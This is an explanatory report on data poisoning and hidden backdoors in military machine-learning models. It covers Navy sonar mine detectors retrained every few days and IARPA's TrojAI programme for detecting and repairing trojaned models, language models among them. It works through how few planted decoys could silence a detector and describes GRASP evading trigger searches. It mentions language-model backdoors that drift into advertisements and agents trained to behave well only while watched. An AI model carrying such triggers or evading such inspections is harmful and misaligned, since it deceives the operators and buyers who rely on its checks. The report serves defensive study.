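Retesting a model after every change takes time, but the US Navy's mine hunters want to update their models much faster. Their underwater vehicles use machine-learning models to pick out possible mines in sonar images. Since 2022 the Navy has worked with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, to update these models within days. Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) retrains them on recordings that the vehicles bring back from sea, and in wartime an enemy may have arranged what those recordings contain.

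### From six months to six days

A model that works well over sand may fail over rock or debris. Updates used to arrive too late to help. In *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles* (Taylor, 2024), DIU's director, Doug Beck, said that operators of the Lionfish, an underwater vehicle, used to remove its software and mail it to engineers, who sent it back six months later.

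DIU chose Arize AI, Domino Data Lab, Fiddler AI, Latent AI and Weights & Biases to build a faster way to retrain the models. The Navy tried their tools at an exercise in autumn 2023. Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino* quotes Commander Eli Ford as saying that crews there collected sensor data, trained new models against a wider range of threats, and returned the updated models to the operators.

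Published retraining and deployment times differ. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* gives a 97% reduction from six months, which comes to about five and a half days. Domino Data Lab claims that retraining fell from 12 months to six days, and deployment from six months to six days. Another Domino Data Lab account gives two weeks for each. If deployment follows retraining, a full update takes 12 days or four weeks, which is still much faster than before.

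Alex Campbell, who led DIU's work with the Navy, told Bloomberg in 2024 that the project had halved the time it took to search the seabed, and that missions were two days shorter and needed ten fewer sailors. He didn't say how many mines the new models found or missed.

The Navy has since spent much more on AMMO. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported that the project was expanding beyond mines. According to Navy Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (2026), the Navy awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million in April 2026 as it tried to clear Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. Domino's chief operating officer said that vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week instead of a year, though this is the supplier's estimate rather than a result from the strait.

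### One update, step by step

Slides by Chen (2025), a captain on the Navy staff, show AMMO connecting a cloud system, a forward base and the MK 18 family of underwater vehicles. They list experiment tracking, performance validation and model lineage (a record of how each model was made). Neither the slides nor Domino's account covers labelling or signing, but any such system needs both in some form.

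An update begins with a side-scan sonar recording. The sonar sends pulses out to both sides of the vehicle and builds an image from the echoes, in which an object on the seabed usually appears as a bright spot with a dark shadow. An enemy can influence the recording without access to a computer by leaving objects on the seabed. This requires none of the timing or knowledge of the water that made loudspeaker attacks on sonar so difficult.

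Someone then labels each object as a mine or as harmless, ideally after a diver or camera has inspected it. A dishonest labeller could call mines harmless, but even correct labels help an enemy that has planted harmless objects resembling mines.

Labelling can also preserve a model's mistakes. If people review only the images that the current model has flagged, the mines it missed never enter the training set as mines. Checking some unflagged images helps, but a small random sample can easily miss rare mines. If five of 10,000 unflagged images show mines, a reviewer who checks 200 at random has only about a 10% chance of seeing even one.

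Developers train the new model on old and new recordings together. In AMMO, three contracted teams shared a platform in a government section of Amazon's cloud. A dishonest employee or an intruder with a stolen account could change images, labels or training code there. The Navy restricts who works on such models. *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a Navy SBIR call for research proposals, required bidders to disclose any foreign nationals they planned to use. Such rules may keep an enemy's agent out of the development team, but the enemy can still leave objects on the seabed.

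Before release, testers run the model on labelled images held back from training. If developers split one mission's images at random, the planted objects end up in both the training and test sets, and a model that has learned to ignore them scores well for doing so.

Engineers also compress the model and convert it to a format the vehicle can run. A release officer then signs the file with a secret key so the vehicle can check where it came from. Anyone who can swap the file between testing and signing can get a valid signature on an untested model.

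The last step is installing the new model. According to Bloomberg, the Navy can send it to a vehicle by remote link when the vehicle surfaces, without taking the vehicle out of the water. *Aligning the Navy's Fleet Experimentation With Capability Development* (Haase, 2025) describes a sailor programming an MK 18 from a rugged laptop on a beach, though not as part of AMMO. An enemy could infect such a laptop or try to transmit a false update. An enemy who has found a weakness in the current model could instead jam the link to keep the vehicle from receiving the correction.

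### How many planted objects it takes

Poisoning is a search, like evasion, but the attacker chooses training examples. Let D be the honest training data and P the attacker's examples. The attacker looks for

choose P, with at most k examples, to maximise J(θ(D + P), x, y),

where θ(D + P) stands for the weights that training produces from the combined data, x is an image of the mine the attacker wants to hide, and y is its correct label, "mine". Unlike in evasion, the attacker leaves x alone and changes the weights, without ever having access to them.

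An invented example shows how small k can be. Suppose the Navy has 5,000 labelled sonar images, and ten of them show mines with an unusual outline. The enemy leaves harmless drums with the same outline where the vehicles will search. Divers inspect the drums, and the labellers correctly mark them as harmless. If the model judged these objects by outline alone, training would lead it to estimate

P(mine | this outline) = 10 / (10 + k),

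where k is the number of drum images. If the vehicle reports anything with at least a 20% chance of being a mine, 41 drum images are enough to silence it, because 10/51 is 19.6%. They make up only 0.8% of the training set.

The enemy needs even fewer drums if the vehicle passes each one more than once. A vehicle that passes each drum eight times records eight images of it, so six drums are enough. If developers also count each recent image ten times to make the model adapt quickly, five images are enough, and a single drum can supply them. Counting each object once, however often the vehicle passed it, would remove much of this advantage. Lowering the reporting threshold to 5% would also remove much of it, because the enemy would need 191 images instead of 41, but the crew would have to investigate more false alarms.

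Poisoning is probably harder than in this example, because a real network uses size, shadow and texture as well as outline, and may learn to tell the drums from the mines. The enemy also has to guess where the Navy will search and whether it will train on the recordings. But even if the decoys never change a model, they help the enemy by taking up the clearance crew's time.

### AutoDetect and poisoned pictures of tanks

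In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, measured how well a different kind of poisoning works on military images. They collected 1,456 public photographs containing 2,438 vehicles labelled as civilian cars, military trucks or tanks. They used no sonar images.

Their attack adapted BadDet, an earlier method for planting a backdoor in an object detector. They blended a small square pattern from IBM's ART library into some of the training pictures and changed the labels in those pictures to "military truck". They then trained two YOLO detectors and checked how often the pattern made the detectors label other vehicles as military trucks. The clean score in the table is F1, which combines missed and false detections. The ranges cover nine pattern sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels across, in pictures 320 pixels wide.

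| Training pictures poisoned | Detector | Attack success | Clean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | YOLOv3 | – | 94% |
| None | YOLOv10 | – | 95% |
| 20% | YOLOv10 | 5–10% | 88–92% |
| 30% | YOLOv3 | 17–29% | 77–86% |
| 30% | YOLOv10 | 17–39% | 80–86% |
| 40% | YOLOv3 | 35–52% | 62–75% |
| 40% | YOLOv10 | 37–50% | 65–77% |

The attack worked poorly. An enemy would have to control hundreds of pictures in a set this small, and the developers would notice the drop in the score on clean pictures. Even the successes may not be evidence of a backdoor, because the detectors often labelled vehicles as trucks at a similar or higher rate in pictures without the pattern. They may have just learned from wrong labels, and Liezenga and colleagues say they can't separate the two effects. The attack did better in the original BadDet study, which used larger public datasets, with up to 75.7% success at 30%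 poisoning.

These results don't rule out poisoning with planted objects. The drums in the example above have correct labels, and the deceptive feature is the whole object instead of a small square in the corner of the image. Liezenga and colleagues warn that subtler attacks with correct labels need far less poisoned data to work against classifiers, and would be much more dangerous if someone adapted them to object detectors.

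AutoDetect, their defence, looks for the pattern before training starts. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then tries to rebuild it. They trained the autoencoder on a large public set of everyday photographs, so it rebuilds natural scenes well and strange patterns badly. AutoDetect slides a window of 25 by 25 pixels over the picture and calculates the average rebuilding error in each position. It flags the picture if

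Φ((q − μ) / s) > t,

where q is the largest window error in the picture, μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of window errors in a small set of clean pictures, and t is a threshold that the user chooses, preferably 0.95 or higher. Φ again gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point. A threshold of 0.95 doesn't mean that 5% of clean pictures will set off an alarm, because μ and s describe single windows and q is the worst of many thousands.

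Liezenga and colleagues tested AutoDetect on equal numbers of clean and poisoned pictures. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned picture scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. AutoDetect scored 0.941 on the military pictures, and 0.965 and 0.970 on two public datasets. PAD, an existing method for locating patches, scored 0.902 on the military pictures but only 0.633 on the largest public set. AutoDetect classified 95% of the pictures correctly on one public set.

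That accuracy would be useful even if poisoned pictures were rare. If 100 of 10,000 training pictures are poisoned with a pattern, and AutoDetect is right about 95% of both poisoned and clean pictures, it flags 95 poisoned pictures and 495 clean ones. Only 16% of the flagged pictures are poisoned, which would be a problem for a harbour guard with minutes to respond, but a developer can look through all 590 in an afternoon.

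Detection is much less reliable for smaller patterns. On the largest public set, AUROC fell to 0.802 for patterns 20 pixels across, 0.527 for 15 pixels and 0.503 for 10 pixels, which is no better than guessing. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patterns can poison a model, yet the 10-pixel pattern produced their best result against YOLOv10 at 30% poisoning, 39.4%. If wrong labels caused that result, finding the pattern would still help a developer find those labels. The developer also needs some pictures known to be clean, although 99 were enough for the military set.

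All the patterns were digital, but a drum on the seabed has a natural echo and shadow, so a sonar version of AutoDetect would be unlikely to flag it. It would be more useful against someone who edits files ashore.

### Models that keep learning

AMMO's engineers decide when to retrain and when to release a model, but in online learning a model adjusts itself without anyone's approval, as with the cognitive sensors in the Navy's 2019 call. The Naval Research Laboratory studied the risk of this approach from 2017 to 2020. *Adversarial Online Learning* (Collins and Dasgupta, 2020) treats the problem as a repeated game that penalizes the attacker for altering data and the learner for wrong answers and for the effort of examining each input.

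The attacker's options can be divided into machine probing and machine teaching. In machine probing, the attacker sends queries to find the model's blind spots. Machine teaching reverses ordinary learning. The attacker starts with the faulty model they want and works out which examples would produce it in as few attempts as possible. An online learner is unusually vulnerable to the two combined because the attacker can supply an example, see how the model's behaviour changes, and choose the next example accordingly.

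Most of their measured results concern defence. They built an algorithm that plays against a model of its opponent and uses the results to choose a response. On product reviews, business reviews and emails, it cut the cost of classification by 30–40% without lowering accuracy. A later version that exploits an attacker's mistakes saved another 5–10% in preliminary tests. They suggest radar and missile detection as possible uses but tested neither. They explain well why continuous learning is risky, but they give no measured results for poisoning and do not address how many decoys would corrupt a sonar model.

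Retraining every few days gives an enemy more chances to plant something and see what happens, although it is not online learning. An update every six months gives the enemy two chances a year, while an update every six days gives about 60. The enemy still has to infer the effect from what the vehicles do, for example whether they return to investigate an object.

The American software company Striveworks (2026) announced a Navy demonstration in which its platform continuously took in new operational data and delivered retrained models within hours. The announcement doesn't mention any attempt to poison the data. Updating models every few hours leaves very little time for a person to ask why a particular object keeps appearing.

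### Speed and inspection

At 30 seconds per image, a person needs 83 hours to look at 10,000 images, so two people working eight-hour days need more than five days. That is almost all of a six-day update but only a small part of a six-month cycle.

However, little inspection seems to have happened during the old delay. In Beck's account, the software was in the mail or with engineers during that time, and he didn't mention anyone searching the data for deception. Going back to six months would mostly give enemies longer to use a mine that the current model can't recognise. If the Navy can retrain and install a model in six days, it could add a week of checks and still be more than ten times as fast as before.

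The risk also depends on whether an update makes the model report more objects, which may waste the crew's time, or fewer, which may leave a mine in a shipping lane. During a trial period, the Navy could run the old and new models together and investigate anything that either one reports. Poisoned recordings could not then hide a mine that the old model would have found. This would produce more false alarms, at most the sum of both models'. It would not help with a new type of mine that the old model never recognised, which is often the reason for retraining.

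An enemy might exploit the Navy's urgency to retrain by laying a few mines of a new type among many harmless lookalikes. Data from such an area therefore needs especially slow, careful inspection, despite the pressure to use it immediately.

### Provenance, signatures, tests and rollback

A provenance record lists which vehicle recorded each training image, when and where, who labelled it, and which models were trained on it. Each entry can include a cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from the file that changes if anyone edits the file. If the Navy learns that an enemy staged one stretch of seabed, it can find every image from there and retrain without them. But even a perfect record would show only that a Navy vehicle recorded the drum, not who put it there or why. A hash also can't reveal a false label that the labeller entered before the hash was calculated.

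Signing protects the model on its way to the vehicle. The vehicle holds a public key that can check signatures but not create them, so capturing the vehicle doesn't let an enemy sign updates. The signature has to cover the compressed file and a version number that the vehicle checks. Without the version number, an enemy could send an old model with a valid signature and bring back a weakness that the Navy had fixed. The Navy could still sign a poisoned model, and an enemy who steals the signing key can sign any update.

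Held-out tests can miss a narrow failure. Suppose a model normally finds 160 of the 200 mines in a test set, including eight of the ten with a particular outline. Poisoning makes it miss all ten. Its score falls from 80% to 76%, a difference that could easily come from the choice of test images. In a separate call for mine-hunting systems, the Defense Innovation Unit asked for at least a 60% chance of correctly classifying a mine on the seabed and at most a 40% chance of a false alarm. A poisoned model could comfortably meet those requirements. Separate results for each type of mine would show the fall from eight out of ten to none, provided the test set includes that type. Testers should also use images from places and missions that supplied none of the training data.

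Rollback means returning to an earlier model when a new one behaves incorrectly. The vehicle's version check rejects old files, but engineers can sign the old weights again as a new release with a higher version number. Choosing how far back to go is harder. With an update every six days, the Navy would release about ten models in two months, and every model trained since the first object was planted may have learned from it. Provenance records narrow the search, but only after someone has identified the suspicious objects.

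Rollback also doesn't correct searches already done with the poisoned model. A lane the Navy declared clear may still contain mines. If the Navy has kept the original sonar recordings, it can run a trusted model over them and send vehicles back to anything the poisoned model missed. If the vehicles saved only the images the model flagged, the Navy has to search the whole lane again.

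## Searching finished models for hidden triggers in the TrojAI programme

A navy that trains its own models can trace a bad one to particular recordings and go back to an earlier version. A model from a contractor or a public repository may come without that history, so the navy has to judge from the finished file whether it hides a backdoor. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop software that could detect backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes test rounds from 2020 to 2024 in which research teams scored very high on some tests and much lower on others.

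### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* describes a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. An attacker has trained it to label anyone with a military patch as a civilian. The model passes the buyer's tests if none of the test pictures contains the patch.

Testers can't try every possible trigger. Even a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, each either black or white, allows 2²⁵ patterns, or about 34 million. At ten milliseconds per pattern, trying them all in one position on one picture would take nearly four days.

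Planting a backdoor takes much less effort. An attacker can download a public model, retrain it slightly and upload it again under a similar name. Reese and colleagues also describe researchers who edited a language model's weights directly, using only 15 ordinary examples and a poisoned version of each. In many cases, the trigger then worked nearly every time, and the model did almost as well as before on ordinary text.

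Nobody seems to have caught an attacker planting hidden triggers in models on a large scale. Researchers who ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. This result is only mildly reassuring, because the detectors often fail on unfamiliar kinds of model.

### How NIST ran the tests

NIST ran the evaluation with partners including Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. The test team trained 19,264 models for more than two dozen rounds of testing and put backdoors in about half of them.

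The first rounds used classifiers of artificial traffic signs. The testers poisoned some of these with the BadNets method, using a coloured polygon as the trigger. They then made the triggers harder to find. Some polygons worked only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour, and some models had up to four triggers. Other triggers were colour filters over the whole picture, so there was no patch to find. In a later round, a patch on one zebra made an object detector miss that zebra while still finding the others.

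Further rounds covered text analysis, malware detection, simulated agents that navigate by themselves, and language models with up to nine billion parameters, but none covered sonar.

Each round began with a public set of models labelled as clean or poisoned, which the research teams used to build their detectors. The teams sent them to NIST, which ran them on a server without internet access, using models the teams had never seen. Because a team could submit about every 12 hours and gradually tune its detector to this test set, NIST also kept a third set of models in reserve. In some later rounds, NIST released only one clean and one poisoned model for training, which is closer to a buyer's situation.

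The testers tried to make all the models accurate and hard to fool with ordinary adversarial patches. Otherwise a detector might flag a badly trained model that had no backdoor, and such false alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. A real sonar model trained on scarce data may be neither accurate nor robust, so a navy should expect more false alarms than the teams got at NIST.

### Scoring a detector's confidence

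For each model, a detector gives the probability that it is poisoned. NIST first scored these answers by cross-entropy,

L = −ln(probability the detector gave to the truth),

averaged over all the models, with lower scores being better. A correct verdict held at 90% confidence scores −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. A coin toss scores −ln 0.5, or 0.69. A wrong verdict at 90% confidence scores 2.30, and at 99% confidence it scores 4.61. In the earlier rounds, the target was 0.345, half the score of a coin toss.

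A detector that is right about 90 models out of 100 averages 0.33 and meets the target if it always reports 90% confidence. If it reports 99% confidence in the same verdicts, it averages 0.47 and fails. Teams soon learned to cap their detectors' confidence and spent a lot of time adjusting probabilities instead of finding backdoors.

NIST therefore switched to AUC, the ranking measure called AUROC in the last section's discussion of AutoDetect. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUC is more useful for a competition than for a purchase, because a buyer with one model has nothing to rank it against and needs to know whether a suspicion score of 0.6 is high.

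### Looking for traces in the weights

Training a backdoor into a model changes its weights, which sometimes leaves a statistical trace. Some detectors look for this trace without running the model. They take hundreds of models known to be clean or poisoned and calculate summary numbers for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. They train an ordinary classifier on these numbers to tell the two groups apart, then apply it to the same numbers from the suspect model.

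The International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley got the following results with this method. The times are for all the models in a round.

| Task of the models | AUC | Cross-entropy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting malware in PDF files | 0.99 | 0.15 | 10 minutes |
| Detecting objects in pictures | 0.75 | 0.64 | 34 hours |
| Crossing a simple grid | 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 minutes |
| Answering questions about a text | 0.95 | 0.09 | 50 minutes |
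| Crossing a randomised grid | 0.95 | 0.23 | 17 minutes |
| Detecting malware in Android apps | 0.99 | 0.11 | 12 minutes |
| Detecting malicious network traffic | 0.72 | 0.97 | 9 minutes |

For network traffic, the trigger detector ranked models better than chance, but its cross-entropy was worse than that of guessing 50% for every model, because it gave some wrong answers very high probabilities. Processing the object-detection models took 34 hours because the software extracted far more numbers from them, and the result was still poor.

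If the supplier started from a known public model, the buyer can subtract that model's weights and examine only what the supplier changed:

P(poisoned) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·(θ − θ_ref) + b)),

where θ and θ_ref are the weights of the delivered and public models, and w and b come from training on known examples. One such detector reached an AUC of 0.99 on image classifiers and 0.96 on one set of object detectors. On the next set of object detectors, which used more varied data, it did no better than guessing (0.52), while the best competing method scored 0.93.

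Two models trained without a public starting point can do the same thing with their weights in completely different places. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, rearranges the weights but leaves every output unchanged. Sorting each layer's weights by size removes this difference. For small networks trained from scratch to read handwritten digits, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But for some image classifiers that shared a starting point, it lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80, presumably because the positions of the weights had been informative.

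A method from the University of California San Diego needs much less data. If a trigger makes a network assign any picture to one chosen class, the network has to map an unusually wide range of internal signals to that class. In many networks, the final-layer weights leading to that class then add up to more than those for other classes. The software adds up the weights for each class and checks for an outlier. The method is designed for triggers that work on every class, so it could easily miss one that only makes the network mistake warships for ferries.

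Detection tends to get harder as models grow, because an attacker can spread the backdoor over many tiny changes. Reese and colleagues caution that larger models also differ in other ways that could explain part of the decline in detection.

For a navy, the biggest obstacle may be finding enough known models for comparison. Even the programme's simpler models, such as image classifiers, took five to ten hours each to train on a high-end graphics processor. At that rate, training 200 comparison models would take eight processors five to ten days, and a detector trained on them might not work on the next design. The Department of Commerce's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, a catalogue entry updated in August 2026, offers some models to start from, which TrojAI trained but didn't use in its rounds. It warns that they may be badly trained and unfit for their stated purpose.

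### Reconstructing the trigger

A second group of detectors tries to work out what the trigger looks like. This is an evasion search with an extra condition. The software takes some clean pictures and looks for one small patch that sends all of them to a chosen class t:

minimise over m and p the average of J(θ, (1 − m)x + mp, t) + λ × (size of m).

Here p is the pattern, m marks the pixels it covers, and λ sets how heavily the search penalizes large patches. The software repeats the search for every class. A large enough patch can make almost any model output almost any class, so finding a patch does not by itself show that the model has a trigger. But if most classes need a patch covering a quarter of the picture and one needs only a few dozen pixels, someone may have trained a trigger for that class into the model.

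The searches soon take a lot of computation, because a trigger that works on only one class of object requires a search for each pair of true and false labels, or 380 searches for 20 classes. Researchers at Purdue University wrote a program, K-Arm, that runs the searches a few steps at a time and continues mainly with the classes whose patches are shrinking fastest. It cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with two well-known earlier methods.

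Object detectors are harder to scan because each picture contains many candidate boxes. NIST allowed ten minutes per model in one round, but existing scanners needed 50 hours on average. The Purdue group's ODSCAN starts with all the boxes and quickly drops those that show little sign of changing class. It finished in a few hundred seconds, with an AUC of 0.95. In the next object-detection round, where the weight-based methods did badly, its AUC was 0.93.

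Text models required another change to the search, because words can't be changed slightly the way pixels can. The Purdue researchers represented each unknown trigger word as a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which a search can adjust gradually. They then checked whether the model was unusually sensitive to the most probable words. Their method's AUC was about 0.9 on 3,839 models.

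Reconstruction was arguably the programme's most successful approach. Purdue's version achieved an AUC of 0.90 to 0.92 in three of the early image rounds and 0.92 to 0.94 in five text rounds. Results depended heavily on the details of the method, though, as Indiana University's version reached only 0.61 to 0.71 in image rounds.

These searches work best when the trigger is small and always the same. A colour filter used as a trigger is harder to find because it changes the whole picture, although some newer methods can search for filters too. An attacker who knows about the search can also train the model to resist it. Indiana researchers built such an attack, GRASP, which changes how the model responds to inputs close to the trigger so that following the gradient no longer leads to the trigger. They report that GRASP evaded gradient-based searches and that the trigger still worked.

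### Probing behaviour, and agents that steer

Detectors can also look for odd reactions to ordinary inputs. SRI International, a research institute, did this with agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. The agents had to cross a grid to a green square without stepping on lava. The poisoned ones headed for the lava when a trigger appeared.

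SRI's software measured how much each input changed the agent's preference for each action and its estimate of future reward. In a clean agent, lava ahead counted against moving forward. In a poisoned agent, this effect could be missing even when no trigger was present. A classifier trained on these measurements reached an AUC of 0.99, and it scored 0.98 on grids with randomly placed lava without further tuning.

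The triggers in these worlds became more realistic over time. In the first grid, the attacker had to alter the numbers passing from the sensor to the agent. In the random grid, the trigger was a cross of five lava squares, which could occur by chance.

The test team then built a simulated vehicle that used lidar, a laser rangefinder, to reach a target and avoid an obstacle while other objects moved around. They trained it to steer towards the obstacle whenever the other objects flanked or followed it in a set formation. Reese and colleagues compare the task to an autonomous vessel crossing a harbour. An enemy could activate such a backdoor at sea by keeping a fishing boat on each side of the vessel, without touching its computer.

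The team also looked for agents that had learned on their own to behave well only while being watched. It found none, although the researchers could easily train agents to behave this way.

Probing works less well when the normal response is unclear. In the harder object-detection round, one program recorded which classes the model confused when shown possible triggers. Its AUC was 0.76, far below ODSCAN's.

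### Perfect scores on language models

For language models, the Purdue group switched from searching for the trigger to searching for the reply it produces. If an attacker has trained a model to answer a secret phrase with a fixed sentence, the model tends to complete that sentence once it has the first word, even without the secret phrase. The group's program, BAIT, appends each token (a word or part of a word) in the model's vocabulary to a set of harmless prompts, follows the most likely continuations, and raises an alarm if one has a suspiciously high probability.

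BAIT scored a perfect AUC of 1.00 in TrojAI's first language-model round, as did a method from SRI. When NIST revised the round, BAIT scored 1.00 again on its first attempt, without tuning. In its developers' own tests on 125 models, including the 12 public ones from TrojAI, BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older search methods.

Yet Reese and colleagues call backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem and a "security crisis". The perfect scores come from a test set of only 12 models with fixed triggers and fixed replies. The testers found these backdoors too easy to detect. A model trained on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase when given only "mercury".

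The next backdoors were subtler. When its trigger appeared, one of these models answered the question correctly and then drifted into an advertisement for an invented product. The wording changed each time, so there is no fixed sentence for BAIT to find. Other researchers have used a topic, such as computer science, as the trigger instead of a particular phrase. A military assistant could similarly give slightly worse advice whenever the conversation turns to one strait, and none of the methods above is designed to find such a backdoor.

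### Triggers nobody planted

Models also pick up shortcuts by accident. If nearly all the cows in a training set stand on grass, the model may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. A search for triggers will find such shortcuts in clean models, and Reese and colleagues call them natural trojans.

Purdue's Ex-Ray is designed to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones. Suppose a patch makes a model classify pictures of frigates as tankers. Ex-Ray compares the internal features that distinguish frigates from tankers with those the patch changes. If they are largely the same, the patch probably exaggerates a real difference between the classes, and Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Adding this check to an existing scanner improved its accuracy by 17–41%.

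Whether a trigger was planted or arose naturally matters more for deciding whether to investigate the supplier than for deciding whether to use the model, because an enemy can paint either kind on a hull just as easily once they find it. Reese and colleagues suggest using the same searches to find and repair ordinary safety flaws, which may become the more common use.

### Detectors on unfamiliar models

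NIST tested detectors from each of three early image rounds on models from the other two. All the models were image classifiers, so this was a fairly easy test. One team's detectors for the December 2020 round did well on that round but poorly on the rounds before and after. SRI's detectors for February 2021 didn't work well on the two earlier rounds. Purdue's detectors improved as the team gained experience, and its last set worked well on one earlier round and reasonably well on the other.

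Some detectors also did much better on the public training models than on hidden ones, which suggests they had partly memorised the training models. Their results on NIST's two hidden sets were similar, so teams don't seem to have gained much by tuning their detectors to the test server.

Moving from pictures to text took substantial new work even when the basic idea stayed the same. The main exceptions were the grid-crossing agents and the revised language-model round, where the new models closely resembled the old ones.

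NIST also examined which models the best detectors got wrong in the February 2021 round. Poisoned models were harder to detect if they had lower accuracy or had finished training quickly. But the round included only 288 of the about 900 million different models that the testers' settings allowed, so conclusions about which combinations of settings are safe to check automatically are tentative, even for traffic signs.

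### Removing a backdoor

A buyer who has waited two years for a model may prefer to repair it. SEAM, a method from Indiana University and the company Peraton, retrains the model on clean pictures with random labels until it loses both the ability to do its task and the backdoor. SEAM then restores that ability by training the model on a small set of correctly labelled pictures.

NIST scored repairs by fidelity:

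F = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × C₁/C₀,

where A is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack succeeds, C is accuracy on ordinary inputs, and 0 and 1 mean before and after the repair. If a repair cuts the attack's success from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 95% to 90%, the fidelity is 0.9 × 0.947, or 0.85. For a clean model the first factor is set at 1, so the score measures only the accuracy that an unnecessary repair has cost.

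On image classifiers, removing suspicious weights gave a fidelity of only 0.52. SRI did much better by keeping the weights and adding a second network, which compares the model's internal activity on each new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures and corrects anything abnormal. Attacks then succeeded 7% of the time, and poisoned models were 96% accurate on ordinary pictures. Reese and colleagues give this method's fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another. In a related test, attacks succeeded 18% of the time with reference pictures from the right source and 29% with pictures from a different source. A navy would therefore need trustworthy pictures from the waters where it plans to use the model.

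Language models were much harder to repair. On a leaderboard with entries up to late December 2024, the best fidelity was 0.52, and the trigger still worked 66% of the time after that repair. That fidelity is not far above the 0.43 that would come from returning every model unchanged. The leaderboard's averages imply that 12 of the 21 models were poisoned and nine were clean, and an unchanged model scores 0 if it is poisoned and 1 if it is clean. Two other methods reduced the trigger's success rate further, to 41% and 58%, but the repaired models scored about 25% and 23% on a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%.

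Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains. Passing tests shows only that a repair stops the triggers the testers knew about.

### What to do about an alarm

Half of TrojAI's models were poisoned, but a buyer will probably meet far fewer, in which case most alarms will be false. For example, if ten models in 1,000 are poisoned, and a detector flags 90% of poisoned models and 10% of clean ones, only nine of its 108 alarms are correct. Rejecting every flagged model would discard 11 clean models for each poisoned one.

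The Indiana researchers suggest using the fast weight analysis to select models for the slower trigger search. This saves computing time, though the weight analysis will miss some backdoors. A successful search also gives the buyer better evidence than the suspicion score from weight analysis, because it produces a trigger that the buyer can test. For a ship detector, the buyer could print the trigger as a patch, fix it to a hull and sail the ship past the camera. If the detector then misses the ship, the buyer has good reason to refuse the model, even if the supplier did not plant a backdoor.

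## What an enemy can recover from a captured vehicle

An enemy needs a copy of a navy's model to study it as closely as a buyer could, and one way to get a copy is to capture a vehicle that runs the model. States have seized several uncrewed craft, and armies regularly collect enemy drones that failed to explode. The accounts below include no report of anyone copying a learned model from these vehicles.

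### Seizures and wreckage, 2016–2026

On 15 December 2016 a small boat from a Chinese submarine rescue ship picked up an American underwater glider about 50 nautical miles north-west of Subic Bay in the Philippines. A US survey ship was trying to recover the glider at the time, according to Hydro International's *U.S. Glider Seized in South China Sea*. In Small Wars Journal's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook on Incident* (2016), the Pentagon called the glider unclassified and said such gliders measure salinity, water temperature and the speed of sound.

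China returned the glider after four days. DoD News' *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook on Return of U.S. Navy* (2016) says the glider had just finished a pre-programmed survey, so it may still have held its route and measurements. The Pentagon didn't say whether anything was missing or China had copied any data.

In late August 2022 an Iranian ship took a Saildrone Explorer, a small uncrewed surface vessel, in the Persian Gulf and released it four hours later, according to USIP. Two days later the Iranian warship Jamaran pulled two more out of the Red Sea and kept them for 18 hours. These two had been operating in the area for more than 200 days and were taking unclassified photographs, according to NAVCENT's *U.S. Navy Statement on Iranian Incident in Red Sea* (2022).

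Both drones came back without their cameras. Al-Monitor's *Cameras missing from US Navy drones briefly seized by Iran, Pentagon says* (2022) reports that it was unclear whether the Iranians had taken the cameras or knocked them off while lifting the drones on deck. The Pentagon said the drones used commercial technology and contained no sensitive information. It is not publicly known whether the crew copied any stored data, or whether the drones ran machine-learning models on board.

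Copying a drive, unlike removing a camera, leaves no visible sign. At 500 megabytes a second, copying a one-terabyte drive takes about 33 minutes. A navy that gets a vehicle back after 18 hours should assume that the captor has copied everything readable and may have added something.

Ukraine has published more about the Russian drones it recovers. In June 2025 its military intelligence agency described the V2U, an attack drone that it said could search for and select targets autonomously. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) lists among its components a solid-state drive, a single GPS module, and a Chinese minicomputer built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer for running neural networks. The agency only assumed that the drone navigates by comparing camera images with stored terrain photographs.

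Sources disagree on whether a person can steer the V2U. Hubina reports that an operator can control it over the mobile network, through a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card. CSIS (2026) cites Ukrainian analysis of intercepted V2Us that found none of the communication parts an operator would need. Russia may have built more than one version. Neither source mentions a recovered machine-learning model.

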